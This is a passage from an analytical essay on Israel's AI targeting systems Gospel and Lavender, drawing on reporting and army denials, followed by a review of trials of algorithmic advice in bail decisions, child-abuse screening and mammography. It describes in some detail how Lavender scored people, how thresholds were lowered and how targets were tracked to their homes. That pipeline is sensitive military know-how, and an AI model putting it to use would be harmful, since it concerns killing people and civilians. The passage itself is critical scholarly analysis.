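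Most of the public evidence comes from anonymous officers, since Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission. Abraham spoke to six officers about Lavender, the system that marks people. +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, published in November 2023, bases its account of a system called the Gospel on seven current and former intelligence staff. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. These accounts agree on a good deal, though some of the same people may have talked to more than one reporter. The army rejects important parts of the accounts.

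### How the systems choose buildings and people

The army keeps a *target bank*, a list of people and places that analysts have researched and officers have approved for attack. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, fills the bank faster, mainly with buildings and other sites. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, it searches intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for patterns. For example, it looks through years of satellite photographs for small changes in the ground where Hamas may have buried a rocket launcher. A former military leader said this took 30 minutes instead of a week.

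The software then ranks the sites by how likely they are to be military targets, and an analyst works down the list. If the analyst accepts a suggestion, a senior officer adds it to the target bank. The file also includes an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. A commander decides whether to attack.

Aviv Kochavi, a former army chief, said that people used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. In the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, the army struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with 100 to 125 a day in the 2014 war. The Gospel didn't find all 15,000, because the army started with a bank of targets built up over years.

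Lavender rates people. As Abraham's interviewees and the Post's sources describe it, the process went like this in the first weeks of the war:

1. Engineers fed Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned what they had in common, such as changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.
2. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
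3. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people.
4. An officer checked each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on this, just to make sure that the target was a man, because the two groups have no women in their military wings.
5. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when the man came home.
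6. Officers estimated how many civilians were in the house. If the number was within the limit, the air force could bomb it, usually at night.

About two weeks into the war, Abraham's sources say, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 percent belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers treat the list almost as an order. The sample was big enough to estimate that share, since with 300 names the margin of error would be only three or four points.

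It is less clear what counted as a correct answer. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil defence workers. If the checkers used the term as loosely, they may have counted a rescue worker on the list as a correct answer.

The 90 percent accuracy figure also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. Lowering the threshold adds people the software identifies with less confidence. Suppose a list of 10,000 names is 90 percent accurate, and officers lower the threshold to add another 10,000 names that are 60 percent accurate. The longer list is 75 percent accurate, but officers may still believe it is 90 percent accurate.

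### What the army denies

The Israeli army (IDF, 2024) gives a very different account on a web page it last updated in October 2026. It says that a trained analyst identifies every target, an authorised officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike. The army calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says that analysts may not treat someone as a target just because the database includes them.

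The army went further in April 2024, in a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Three people familiar with Lavender told the Post that it scores each person on how likely they are to be a member. In footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture, the head of an Israeli intelligence unit's AI centre described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and then choosing a threshold. He added that people make the final decisions.

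The army's other claims may accurately describe its rules, but Kingsley found that practice varied from unit to unit. Some officers accepted a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units it was enough that Lavender listed him. The army replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

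The Post's sources describe a similar range, with checks on a suggested target taking from three minutes to five hours. Analysts had needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender match, but the army cut this to one when the war began, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any. One person thought halving the work was acceptable in a war, but said soldiers then "sometimes cut all the work".

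The anonymous accounts also conflict on dates. One of Abraham's officers said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said officers got permission to adopt Lavender's list automatically about two weeks into the war, and another said the list of people to track grew to tens of thousands some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If the first officer is right, many of the strikes on junior militants came before officers could treat the list as an order. Lavender would then be less important than its fame suggests, though officers had already been using it as an aid.

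### How a mood becomes a number

Before this war, Israeli officers approved many strikes in Gaza only if they expected no civilians to be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, but rarely ten or more. At 1 p.m. on October 7, according to Kingsley, the military leadership let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike and made the lowest-ranking fighters targets. In the American-led campaign against Islamic State, a general told a defence magazine that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he had needed special permission to risk 15.

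The next evening, a second order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials called it a cap. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt told the Times that officers might have read it as a quota. The army removed the 500-a-day figure two days later.

Many officers described a vengeful mood. Five senior officers used the Hebrew slang phrase "harbu darbu", which means attacking an enemy without restraint. The officer Abraham calls B., who praised the cold machine, said the atmosphere at first was "painful and vindictive". Another officer thought the policy so permissive that it had "an element of revenge", but said nobody had told them revenge was the aim.

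A senior officer gave Kingsley a different reason for the new limits, saying that Israel's leaders believed the country's existence was at stake and feared that Hamas's allies in Lebanon would invade too. Fear, or a calm decision that killing Hamas's fighters mattered more than sparing civilians, could explain a limit of 20 as well as anger could. Nobody measured the commanders' feelings, so the main evidence is the timing of the new limits and the officers' memories of the mood.

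The later changes are no easier to interpret. On November 5, the leadership began requiring special permission to risk more than 10 civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat to troops. By late January, officers needed permission for nearly every strike that endangered more than 10 civilians, unless the target was one of Hamas's most senior commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered 10 or fewer. The tighter rules might mean that people were calming down, but the army was also running short of guidance kits for its bombs and facing an outcry abroad and pressure from the United States.

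If anger did help to set the limits, some of it was incidental. Anger at Hamas is integral to the decision to fight Hamas, but a junior member's neighbours had not attacked anyone, so that anger was irrelevant to how many of them a strike should be allowed to kill. A grieving soldier could misjudge only the files he reviewed, whereas the 1 p.m. order covered every mid-ranking officer planning strikes, including any who felt calm.

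Officers also lowered the score needed to mark someone as a target. B. said that commanders shouted for more targets, and that on days when nobody scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold." Lavender's targets then included police officers and civil defence workers, and B. thought it a shame to waste bombs on them. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He told Abraham that, in retrospect, this seemed a serious decision to have left to him.

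These changes brought back the noise that a fixed rule is supposed to remove. Suppose Lavender gives a man a score of 70. On Tuesday the threshold is 80, so he is not a target. On Wednesday the list runs short and officers lower the threshold to 65. He becomes a target, although neither he nor his score has changed.

The limit on civilian deaths could still restrain officers. B. said it fell from 15 to 5 after the first week, which made attacking "really difficult" because officers could no longer attack a man whose whole family was at home. The army then raised the limit again.

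Pressure also shortened the checks. A source who worked in the army's targeting centre told +972 Magazine that staff felt their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. Unlike the students who relied less on their anger when they expected to explain their punishments, these analysts expected questions mainly about speed. Eleven officers told the Times that the army rarely tried to count the civilians a strike had killed, even when it reviewed the strike afterwards. By December 2024, the army was known to have dismissed only two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers.

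### Fixed rules and "moral cover"

Reserve officers gave a more favourable account to a sociologist whose study appeared in 2026. One said he had tested an AI system against a group of intelligence officers and found it more accurate in most cases. He said he would have bombed more innocent people if he had followed the officers. His test isn't public, so outsiders can't check how he decided who was innocent. The Post reports that an internal audit found a different tool, which processed language, less accurate than a human officer.

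Another officer praised the Gospel for enforcing rules. It won't accept a target without two independent sources, whereas a person might give in to a colleague who asks for a favour. This resembles Arkin's hope that engineers could build the laws of war into a robot. But the officer also said that analysts normally ignored sites with a score below 80 percent, and that users could choose to investigate them in wartime. So people could still lower the threshold when they wanted more targets, even though the software enforced the two-source rule.

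An air force officer said that the air force documents every bomb and won't destroy a house just because it spoils a ground commander's view. But the commander can ask a nearby tank crew to shell the house, he said, and the crew will leave little record. Formal target lists can stop some impulsive violence, because a commander who has to name a target and defend it to a lawyer can't order a strike on a building only because he dislikes it.

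A third officer thought that the lists had mostly made destruction easier to justify. If the system finds a missile under a building, he said, the target gives him an "excuse" and "moral cover" for killing the hundreds of people who live there. He doubted that it mattered, once the town of Beit Hanoun was a pile of dust, whether there had really been a target under every house.

His complaint is close to what philosophers call laundering, except that each target may be real. The lawyer sees a single file that gives a good reason for one strike. Nobody has to justify flattening the neighbourhood, because each file covers only one target. Ben Daniel (2026) similarly argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. This problem would remain even if the software never marked the wrong person.

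The interviews also contain evidence that officers did not welcome a machine to blame. Analysts distrusted the scores and abandoned many systems because they couldn't understand the reasons for the scores. To win them over, developers showed them the name of a respected former colleague who had reviewed the target, which made them more willing to rely on the score. When a senior officer proposed sending the highest-scoring targets straight to the aircraft, the army refused, partly because it didn't want mistakes "without owners".

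These officers demanded a story they could defend, while B. said he added nothing except a stamp of approval. They and B. may have worked in different units or at different times. Officers who talk to a critical magazine are also more likely to regret what they did, and reservists who talk to a researcher may want to protect their service's reputation. Neither group is a random sample, so we can't tell from their accounts how common either attitude was.

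### Fewer mistakes and more deaths

A short formula shows how the officer who tested the AI could be right about accuracy while the software still led to more civilian deaths:

expected civilian deaths = N × (e + c)

N is the number of strikes, e is the chance that the person targeted is a civilian, and c is the average number of bystanders killed per strike. For simplicity, the formula assumes that every strike kills its intended target.

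Suppose an army that chooses targets by hand carries out 50 strikes, picks the wrong person in 20 percent of them, and kills an average of two bystanders per strike. It then buys software that halves the error rate and allows 1,000 strikes. Later, in a more vengeful mood, it loosens its limit on bystander deaths, and the average rises to five per strike. These figures are invented.

| | Strikes (N) | Wrong target (e) | Bystanders per strike (c) | Civilian deaths | Fighters killed | Civilians per fighter |
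|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 50 | 0.2 | 2 | 110 | 40 | 2.8 |
| With software | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 2,100 | 900 | 2.3 |
| With software and a looser limit | 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 5,100 | 900 | 5.7 |

Better accuracy saves one life in every ten strikes, because the army targets one fewer civilian by mistake. But each strike still kills two bystanders, so the saving disappears once the army carries out 53 strikes instead of 50. In the second row, 2,100 civilians die, but the army targeted only 100 of them by mistake, so 2,000 would still die with perfect software.

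Both sides can cite true figures from the second row. The army can say it kills fewer civilians for every fighter, since the ratio falls from 2.8 to 2.3, while its critics can say civilian deaths have risen nineteenfold. The Israeli army told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage", which could be true of each strike even if it is false of the war as a whole. Whether killing 860 more fighters is worth 1,990 more civilian lives is a moral question that the software's accuracy can't settle.

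Supporters such as Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America also argue that the faster Israel finds and destroys its enemy's capabilities, the shorter the war will be, with fewer casualties. If he is right, many strikes early on mean fewer later, and N should cover the whole war.

Gaza gives this argument little support so far. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, more than in the next eight months combined, and the war continued. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that by May 2025, the army's own records listed about 8,900 of 47,653 militants as dead or probably dead. A slower campaign might have lasted even longer, but there is no way to know.

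We can't use the formula to estimate civilian deaths from Lavender, because the numbers of Lavender strikes and of bystanders killed in them are not public. With 37,000 strikes, a 10 percent error rate and 20 bystanders per strike, it would give about 744,000 civilian deaths, nearly a third of Gaza's population and many times any count of the dead. But the reported 37,000 were people the system had marked, and the army did not bomb all of them. Officers could risk up to 20 bystanders per strike without special permission, so the average was presumably lower.

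### Policy or software

Some experts blame the orders more than the software. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, the technology writer Brian Merchant says that "the problem isn't with the AI" and that AI gives armies a rationale for violence they already wanted. The timing partly supports this view, since the order allowing 20 civilian deaths per strike came two weeks before officers could adopt Lavender's list automatically.

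Much of the early bombing also had little to do with lists of people. The army said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days were "power targets", such as residential towers and government offices. Sources who had worked on such targets said their main purpose was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. The idea goes back to a doctrine from Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon. In the 2014 war, the army had already killed 606 people by bombing family homes.

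Civilians remained a large share of the dead long after those first weeks. The army's records from May 2025, compared with a total death toll of 53,000, suggest that about 83 percent of the dead were civilians. The army did not dispute this when +972 first asked, but three weeks later it told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect. The true share could be lower, since the records leave out fighters whom the army couldn't name, or higher, since the official toll probably misses many of the dead. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports an even higher share for the offensive Israel renewed in March 2025.

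These totals cover all killings, including shootings by ground troops, and can't be divided into deaths with and without AI. But they suggest that Israeli forces could kill civilians at a very high rate after the mass bombing of Lavender's junior targets had stopped. That fits the view that the rules of engagement mattered most.

But the software probably mattered too. Eleven officers and officials told the Times that the air force used up much of its prewar target bank within days. Intelligence sources said it had run out of targets with military value after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. The army still required a target for each strike. Without the software, it would have had to bomb less, accept worse evidence or drop the requirement. Bombing less would probably have saved lives, while the other two options might have killed more people.

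Dividing the blame is hard because the terms in the formula multiply. In the invented example, a looser limit without software gives 50 × (0.2 + 5) = 260 civilian deaths, 150 more than before. Software without the looser limit adds 1,990. Together they add 4,990, which is 2,850 more than the two separate increases combined. Those 2,850 deaths occur only with both the software and the looser limit, so we can't assign them to one or the other. In Gaza, software and policy are even harder to separate, because the decision to target the lowest-ranking fighters also raised the number of strikes.

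To measure the software's effect, researchers would need to see the same war fought under the same orders without target-finding systems. The 2014 war is a poor substitute, since Israel fought it with stricter limits and had not just suffered an attack like that of October 7. Kingsley's reporting suggests a better comparison, because in the same weeks some units accepted Lavender's identifications while others insisted on hearing a man talk about his role in Hamas. If those units worked in similar areas, the army could compare whom they killed, though it may not have the records because it rarely counted the civilian dead.

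The army could also check whether anger moved the thresholds by looking at when officers lowered them. Lowering them after days when Israeli soldiers died would point to anger, while lowering them when the list ran short would more likely point to the demand for targets, which is the explanation B. gave.

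## Whether outcomes improved where machine advice was tested

Courts, child protection agencies and hospitals keep better records of what happens to people than the Israeli army kept in Gaza. Researchers have used those records to check whether machine advice reduced crimes, injuries and missed cancers, and the results vary considerably by field.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test follows people after the decision and counts what happened to them. Checking whether officials agreed with the machine isn't enough, because they may have followed bad advice. The test also needs similar cases that people decided without the machine. If deaths fall the year after a hospital buys a program, they may have been falling anyway. The simplest way to get a fair comparison is to choose at random which cases get the machine's advice.

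Bail decisions are also hard to evaluate because there is no evidence of how people whom judges jailed, like Keith White, would have behaved if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or commit a crime, a failure rate of 15 percent. A program would also have released 80 people, including 70 whom the judge released, 8 of whom failed, and 10 whom the judge jailed. If those 10 would all have behaved well, the program's failure rate is 8 in 80, or 10 percent. If they would all have failed, it is 18 in 80, or 22.5 percent.

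Researchers can guess what the 10 jailed defendants would have done if released by looking at similar defendants whom a judge did release. But the judge may have jailed the 10 for a reason that isn't in the records. Many courts leave the choice of judge partly to chance by giving a case to whoever is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see much the same mix of people. Researchers can then use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate roughly what some of the people jailed by strict judges would have done.

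### A simulation of bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used both methods on the cases of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the team trained a program to predict missed court dates.

The judges had released almost half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court. That alone doesn't prove the judges made a mistake, since they might have known the risk and accepted it. So Kleinberg and colleagues compared whom lenient and stricter judges jailed. A stricter judge who ranks defendants correctly should first jail the riskiest of the people a lenient colleague would release. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have found all the extra people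 they jailed among the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

This comparison is fairly reliable because it only adds people to jail, and the lenient judges' records show what those people do when free. The study's best-known figures depend on more guesswork. If the program had chosen whom to jail and jailed as many people as the judges did, about a quarter fewer defendants would have missed court. Alternatively, the city could have jailed about 42 percent fewer people with no more missed court dates. Both figures assume that people the judges jailed would have behaved like similar people they released. The results were broadly similar under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have known that the records left out.

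Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model of the judges' own habits, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. Releasing people in the order the model predicted worked much better than the judges' actual decisions. So when judges departed from their habits, their decisions usually got worse. The team suggests that mood or the defendant's appearance may have caused these departures, but it had no data on the judges' moods.

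No New York judge used the program, and the team didn't propose to let it decide cases. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same decisions and gave a more cautious estimate of how many judges go wrong. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes his finding that at least 32 percent of the judges made decisions inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, economists' standard model of someone who weighs costs by how likely they are. The true share may be higher, but his analysis doesn't rule out that most judges made reasonable choices.

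### Judges who overrode the algorithm

The New York study compares judges with a program they never saw. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The data include 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored defendants from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and recommended jail for those who scored 6. Judges overrode 54 percent of its recommendations for jail and 12 percent of its recommendations for release.

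A judge may override the algorithm because they agree about who is risky but want to jail more people, or because they think it ranked the defendants wrongly. To separate these two reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 85 percent with the lowest risk scores. In this comparison, a judge who was stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranked defendants in the same order would do exactly as well as the algorithm.

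Angelova and colleagues still had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Court shifts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everybody. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They then extended the line through those points to a release rate of 100 percent and estimated that about 14.7 percent of all defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score. Without the near-random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from none to 98 percent of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

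An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. On average, overrides raised the share of released defendants who got into trouble by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 percent. About 69 percent of judges seem to have done worse than if they had picked people to release at random, though the figure could plausibly be from about 40 to 97 percent.

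Angelova and colleagues point out that if every defendant had been released, 14.7 percent would have got into trouble, compared with 15.9 percent of those the judges did release. This strongly suggests that judges jailed many of the wrong people, but releasing everyone would still have led to more trouble in total. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of them got into trouble. Releasing all 100 would have meant about 15 in trouble and 17 fewer in jail.

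The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and had similar experience and politics. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but no other characteristic the researchers checked made a clear difference.

The better judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm didn't have. The researchers modeled each group's usual decisions using the facts that both the judges and the algorithm could see. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, and the weaker ones did worse than theirs. Making all the judges consistent would therefore have helped the weaker ones and held back the better ones. In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, and less on race.

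These judges also set money bail less often and more often ordered supervision or drug treatment, options that an algorithm that only sorts people into "release" and "detain" doesn't have. Their success is harder to interpret as a result, because if treatment keeps people out of trouble, some of these judges may have changed what defendants did instead of predicting it better.

### Whether emotion caused the judges' errors

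Judges in the study made harsher bail decisions after an unrelated violent crime, which looks like an emotional reaction. In the four shifts after a judge saw a defendant arrested for a violent crime while free awaiting trial, the judge's release rate was 5.4 percentage points lower. The effect had disappeared by the fourth shift. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. The extra jailing made no detectable difference to how many released people got into trouble.

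The weaker judges reacted, while the better ones hardly changed, although the difference between the two groups is of borderline statistical significance. The pattern resembles the harsher sentences in Louisiana after a football defeat. But Angelova and colleagues explain it mainly by memory, since a vivid crime comes to mind easily and makes the next defendant seem more dangerous. Nobody asked the judges how they felt, so anger and fear of blame remain other possible explanations.

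Even if emotion explains the whole reaction, it followed a rare event and lasted only a few shifts. In everyday cases, the weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They also gave too little weight to warnings in the file that did predict trouble. A calm judge with the same mistaken beliefs would make the same errors. The study is strong evidence that most judges' exceptions did harm, but it doesn't show that emotion was the reason.

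### When chance decided whether a judge saw the advice

Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm, so their study doesn't show whether those judges would have done worse without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai 2024) reports a trial that tested the effect of an algorithm's recommendation by randomly selecting the cases in which a judge saw it. The judge's decisions about cash bail were no more accurate with the recommendation than without it.

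Preliminary results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) had already suggested that the tool changed little. There were hints that it made the judge more lenient towards women at any level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky. The recommendations looked harsher than necessary unless a court puts great weight on preventing missed hearings and new crimes. If they were too harsh, a judge who ignored some of them may have helped defendants.

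One judge is a small sample, but other research has found similar results. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The New York simulation is best read as an estimate of what a court might gain if it followed a program's advice. Courts that only offer judges the advice have gained much less.

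### A risk score for reports of child abuse

The result in child protection was more encouraging. When someone in one Colorado county reports that a child may be in danger, a team of about five social workers has minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and it sends one for about 30 percent of reports. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial there between November 2020 and March 2022, covering 4,681 children.

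A program scored each child from 1 to 20 on how likely the agency was to place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below half a percent, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. The program relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and used no information from the new report. Workers could already look up nearly all the same records, but it took time. The trial randomly assigned each household to a group whose scores the team saw or a group whose scores it did not, and a household stayed in its group if someone reported it again.

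Foster care placements, like arrests, partly reflect officials' own decisions. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by measuring harm with statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17.

That result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and the data are consistent with anything from a 43 percent fall to a very slight rise. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergencies, into one index of harm. This index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is significant (p = 0.046), but they had not decided in advance how to combine the six. All six fell, and the results held up when the six were combined in other ways. A real benefit seems likely, though its size is very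 uncertain.

Workers wrote down the tool's scores in at least 73 percent of cases where they had them, so they weren't ignoring it. But they didn't investigate more children overall, or investigate children with high scores more often than before. They picked different children in ways the score doesn't explain. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen scores, compared with 6 percent when it hadn't.

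Teams that had scores mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time slightly more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score summed up the family's history and left the team more time to ask what was new. A child with a score of 20 might have had a visit from an investigator the month before, so another visit would add little, while a child with a lower score might have a new adult living in the house. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

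The scores may also have corrected a racial bias. Teams without them investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, while teams with them investigated both groups at about the same rate. The trial included only 170 Black children, so this finding is tentative.

Nobody could test the program by itself, because the law requires an investigation of some reports regardless of their score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how it would have done under assumptions that favoured it. Teams with scores did slightly better than the program's estimated performance, but the difference could be due to chance. By the same estimate, the program alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families. The trial supports giving people a prediction and letting them decide, but gives little support for making them follow it.

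### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to one that used AI. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

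Breast cancer screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for the standard method. The rest were *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening. Healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that an earlier analysis found a 44 percent drop in radiologists' reading workload.

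There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a 12 percent fall that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial's main aim was to show that AI didn't increase interval cancers by more than 20 percent. The data are consistent with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, so AI narrowly met that limit.

Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would apparently not have appeared within two years. Lund University says that most of them were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding them early could save lives, but the trial didn't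 compare deaths. Some might never have harmed the woman, in which case her treatment was unnecessary.

Gommers and colleagues report no measure of tiredness, so their trial does not show that AI helps because it doesn't tire. Radiologists in the AI group read less, knew which examinations the software had rated as high risk, and saw marks on suspicious areas. Any of these could have helped, and a rested radiologist might have benefited as much as an exhausted one. The trial does show that a hospital can cut the amount of reading without missing noticeably more cancers. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that large workloads and a shortage of breast radiologists make it hard for several countries to keep using two readers.

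Radiologists read every mammogram in the trial, so it doesn't show how the software would perform alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that tested AI without a radiologist. AI alone found 2 percent fewer cancers than two radiologists, and one radiologist with AI found 4 percent more. Both met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

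### When a person and a machine do better together

In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that a person working with AI usually did not do better than both the person and the AI alone, contrary to what opponents of full automation often assume. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

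*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated successor by the same team, covers many more experiments and reaches the same conclusion. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

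A person working with a program can do worse than the program alone, as an invented example shows. The program answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the person answers 80 correctly. When they work together, the person overrides 15 of the program's answers. Five of the overrides correct a mistake and ten replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the pair gets 85 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the program. As Meehl argued, exceptions help only if they are right more often than wrong. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied were in much the same position as the person in this example.

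The effect of pairing people with AI depends on which is stronger alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the results of the 2024 review. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. People who are better than the AI at a task can often tell when its advice is bad, but others usually can't.

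People working with a machine sometimes do better than the machine alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points on average, which put them above GPT-4o's own score. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, still raised them by 16 points. So a machine's own score is an imperfect guide to how much it helps people. But both models date from 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes for people to correct.

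People make two opposite mistakes when they use advice. One is *automation bias*, accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes pathologists who used a program to tell types of liver cancer apart. They became more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People in the drone simulation who followed the robot's random opinions made the same kind of mistake.

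Staff can also err by ignoring good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Telling staff to trust the machine less would therefore help the pathologists when the program was wrong but worsen the radiologists' performance.

People can sometimes tell bad advice from good. An earlier draft by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) mentions a study of child abuse hotline workers, who were more likely to override a score when the system had miscalculated it. The workers had other information about the family, so a badly wrong score could look odd to them. A pathologist who relies on the program to interpret an unclear image has less information to check its interpretation against.

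Machine advice can also reinforce prejudice. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, some with an estimate of how likely the defendant was to reoffend. The estimate lowered the chance of prison for well-off defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 percent and raised it for poorer ones from 45.8 to 61.2 percent. This could happen even if the judges were calm and rested.

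### The cases side by side

The tests differ in more than their results. The table sets out who made the important choices in each one.

| | New York bail | Mid-Atlantic bail | Colorado child protection | Swedish screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine predicted | Missed court dates | Missed court dates and new arrests | Placement in foster care | Signs of cancer |
| Who set the threshold | Researchers, who matched the judges' jailing rate | The tool's designers, though judges could override it | Nobody in advance; each team decided | The trial's rules for one or two readers; radiologists decided whom to recall |
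| Change in volume | None, by design | None in the comparison, by design | No change in investigations | Same screening programme, 44% less reading |
| Who answered for errors | Nobody, since it was a simulation | The judge who made the decision | The team, in a unanimous decision | The radiologists who read the images |
| Who measured the result | Economists and computer scientists, from court records | Economists, from court records | Economists, from hospital records | Swedish researchers, from cancer diagnoses |

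The Colorado and Swedish trials are the strongest evidence that machine advice improved real outcomes. In both, the machine could not increase the number of people affected, because the Colorado county had a limited number of investigators and Sweden invites women to screening by age. Better judgement could therefore reduce harm without extra decisions cancelling the gain, as they did in the invented benefits office and may have done in Gaza. If the county had used the score to investigate twice as many families, we couldn't tell from the trial's results whether children would have been better off.

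The hospital records also make the Colorado result more convincing. The New York simulation had no such outside check, because the program and its test both used missed court dates. In the simulation, though, the same program would also have reduced other crimes, including violent ones.

None of the four studies tested whether people feel less responsible when a machine takes part. The row on who answered for errors describes who made the decisions, and the studies don't report whether anyone had to explain a particular mistake. They also didn't ask judges, social workers or radiologists whether a decision still felt like their own. Albright's evidence on whether machine advice gives judges cover includes their decisions but not the harm that followed. To test the effects on both harm and responsibility, a trial would have to randomise the advice, count the harm and vary whether people expected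 questions about their decisions.
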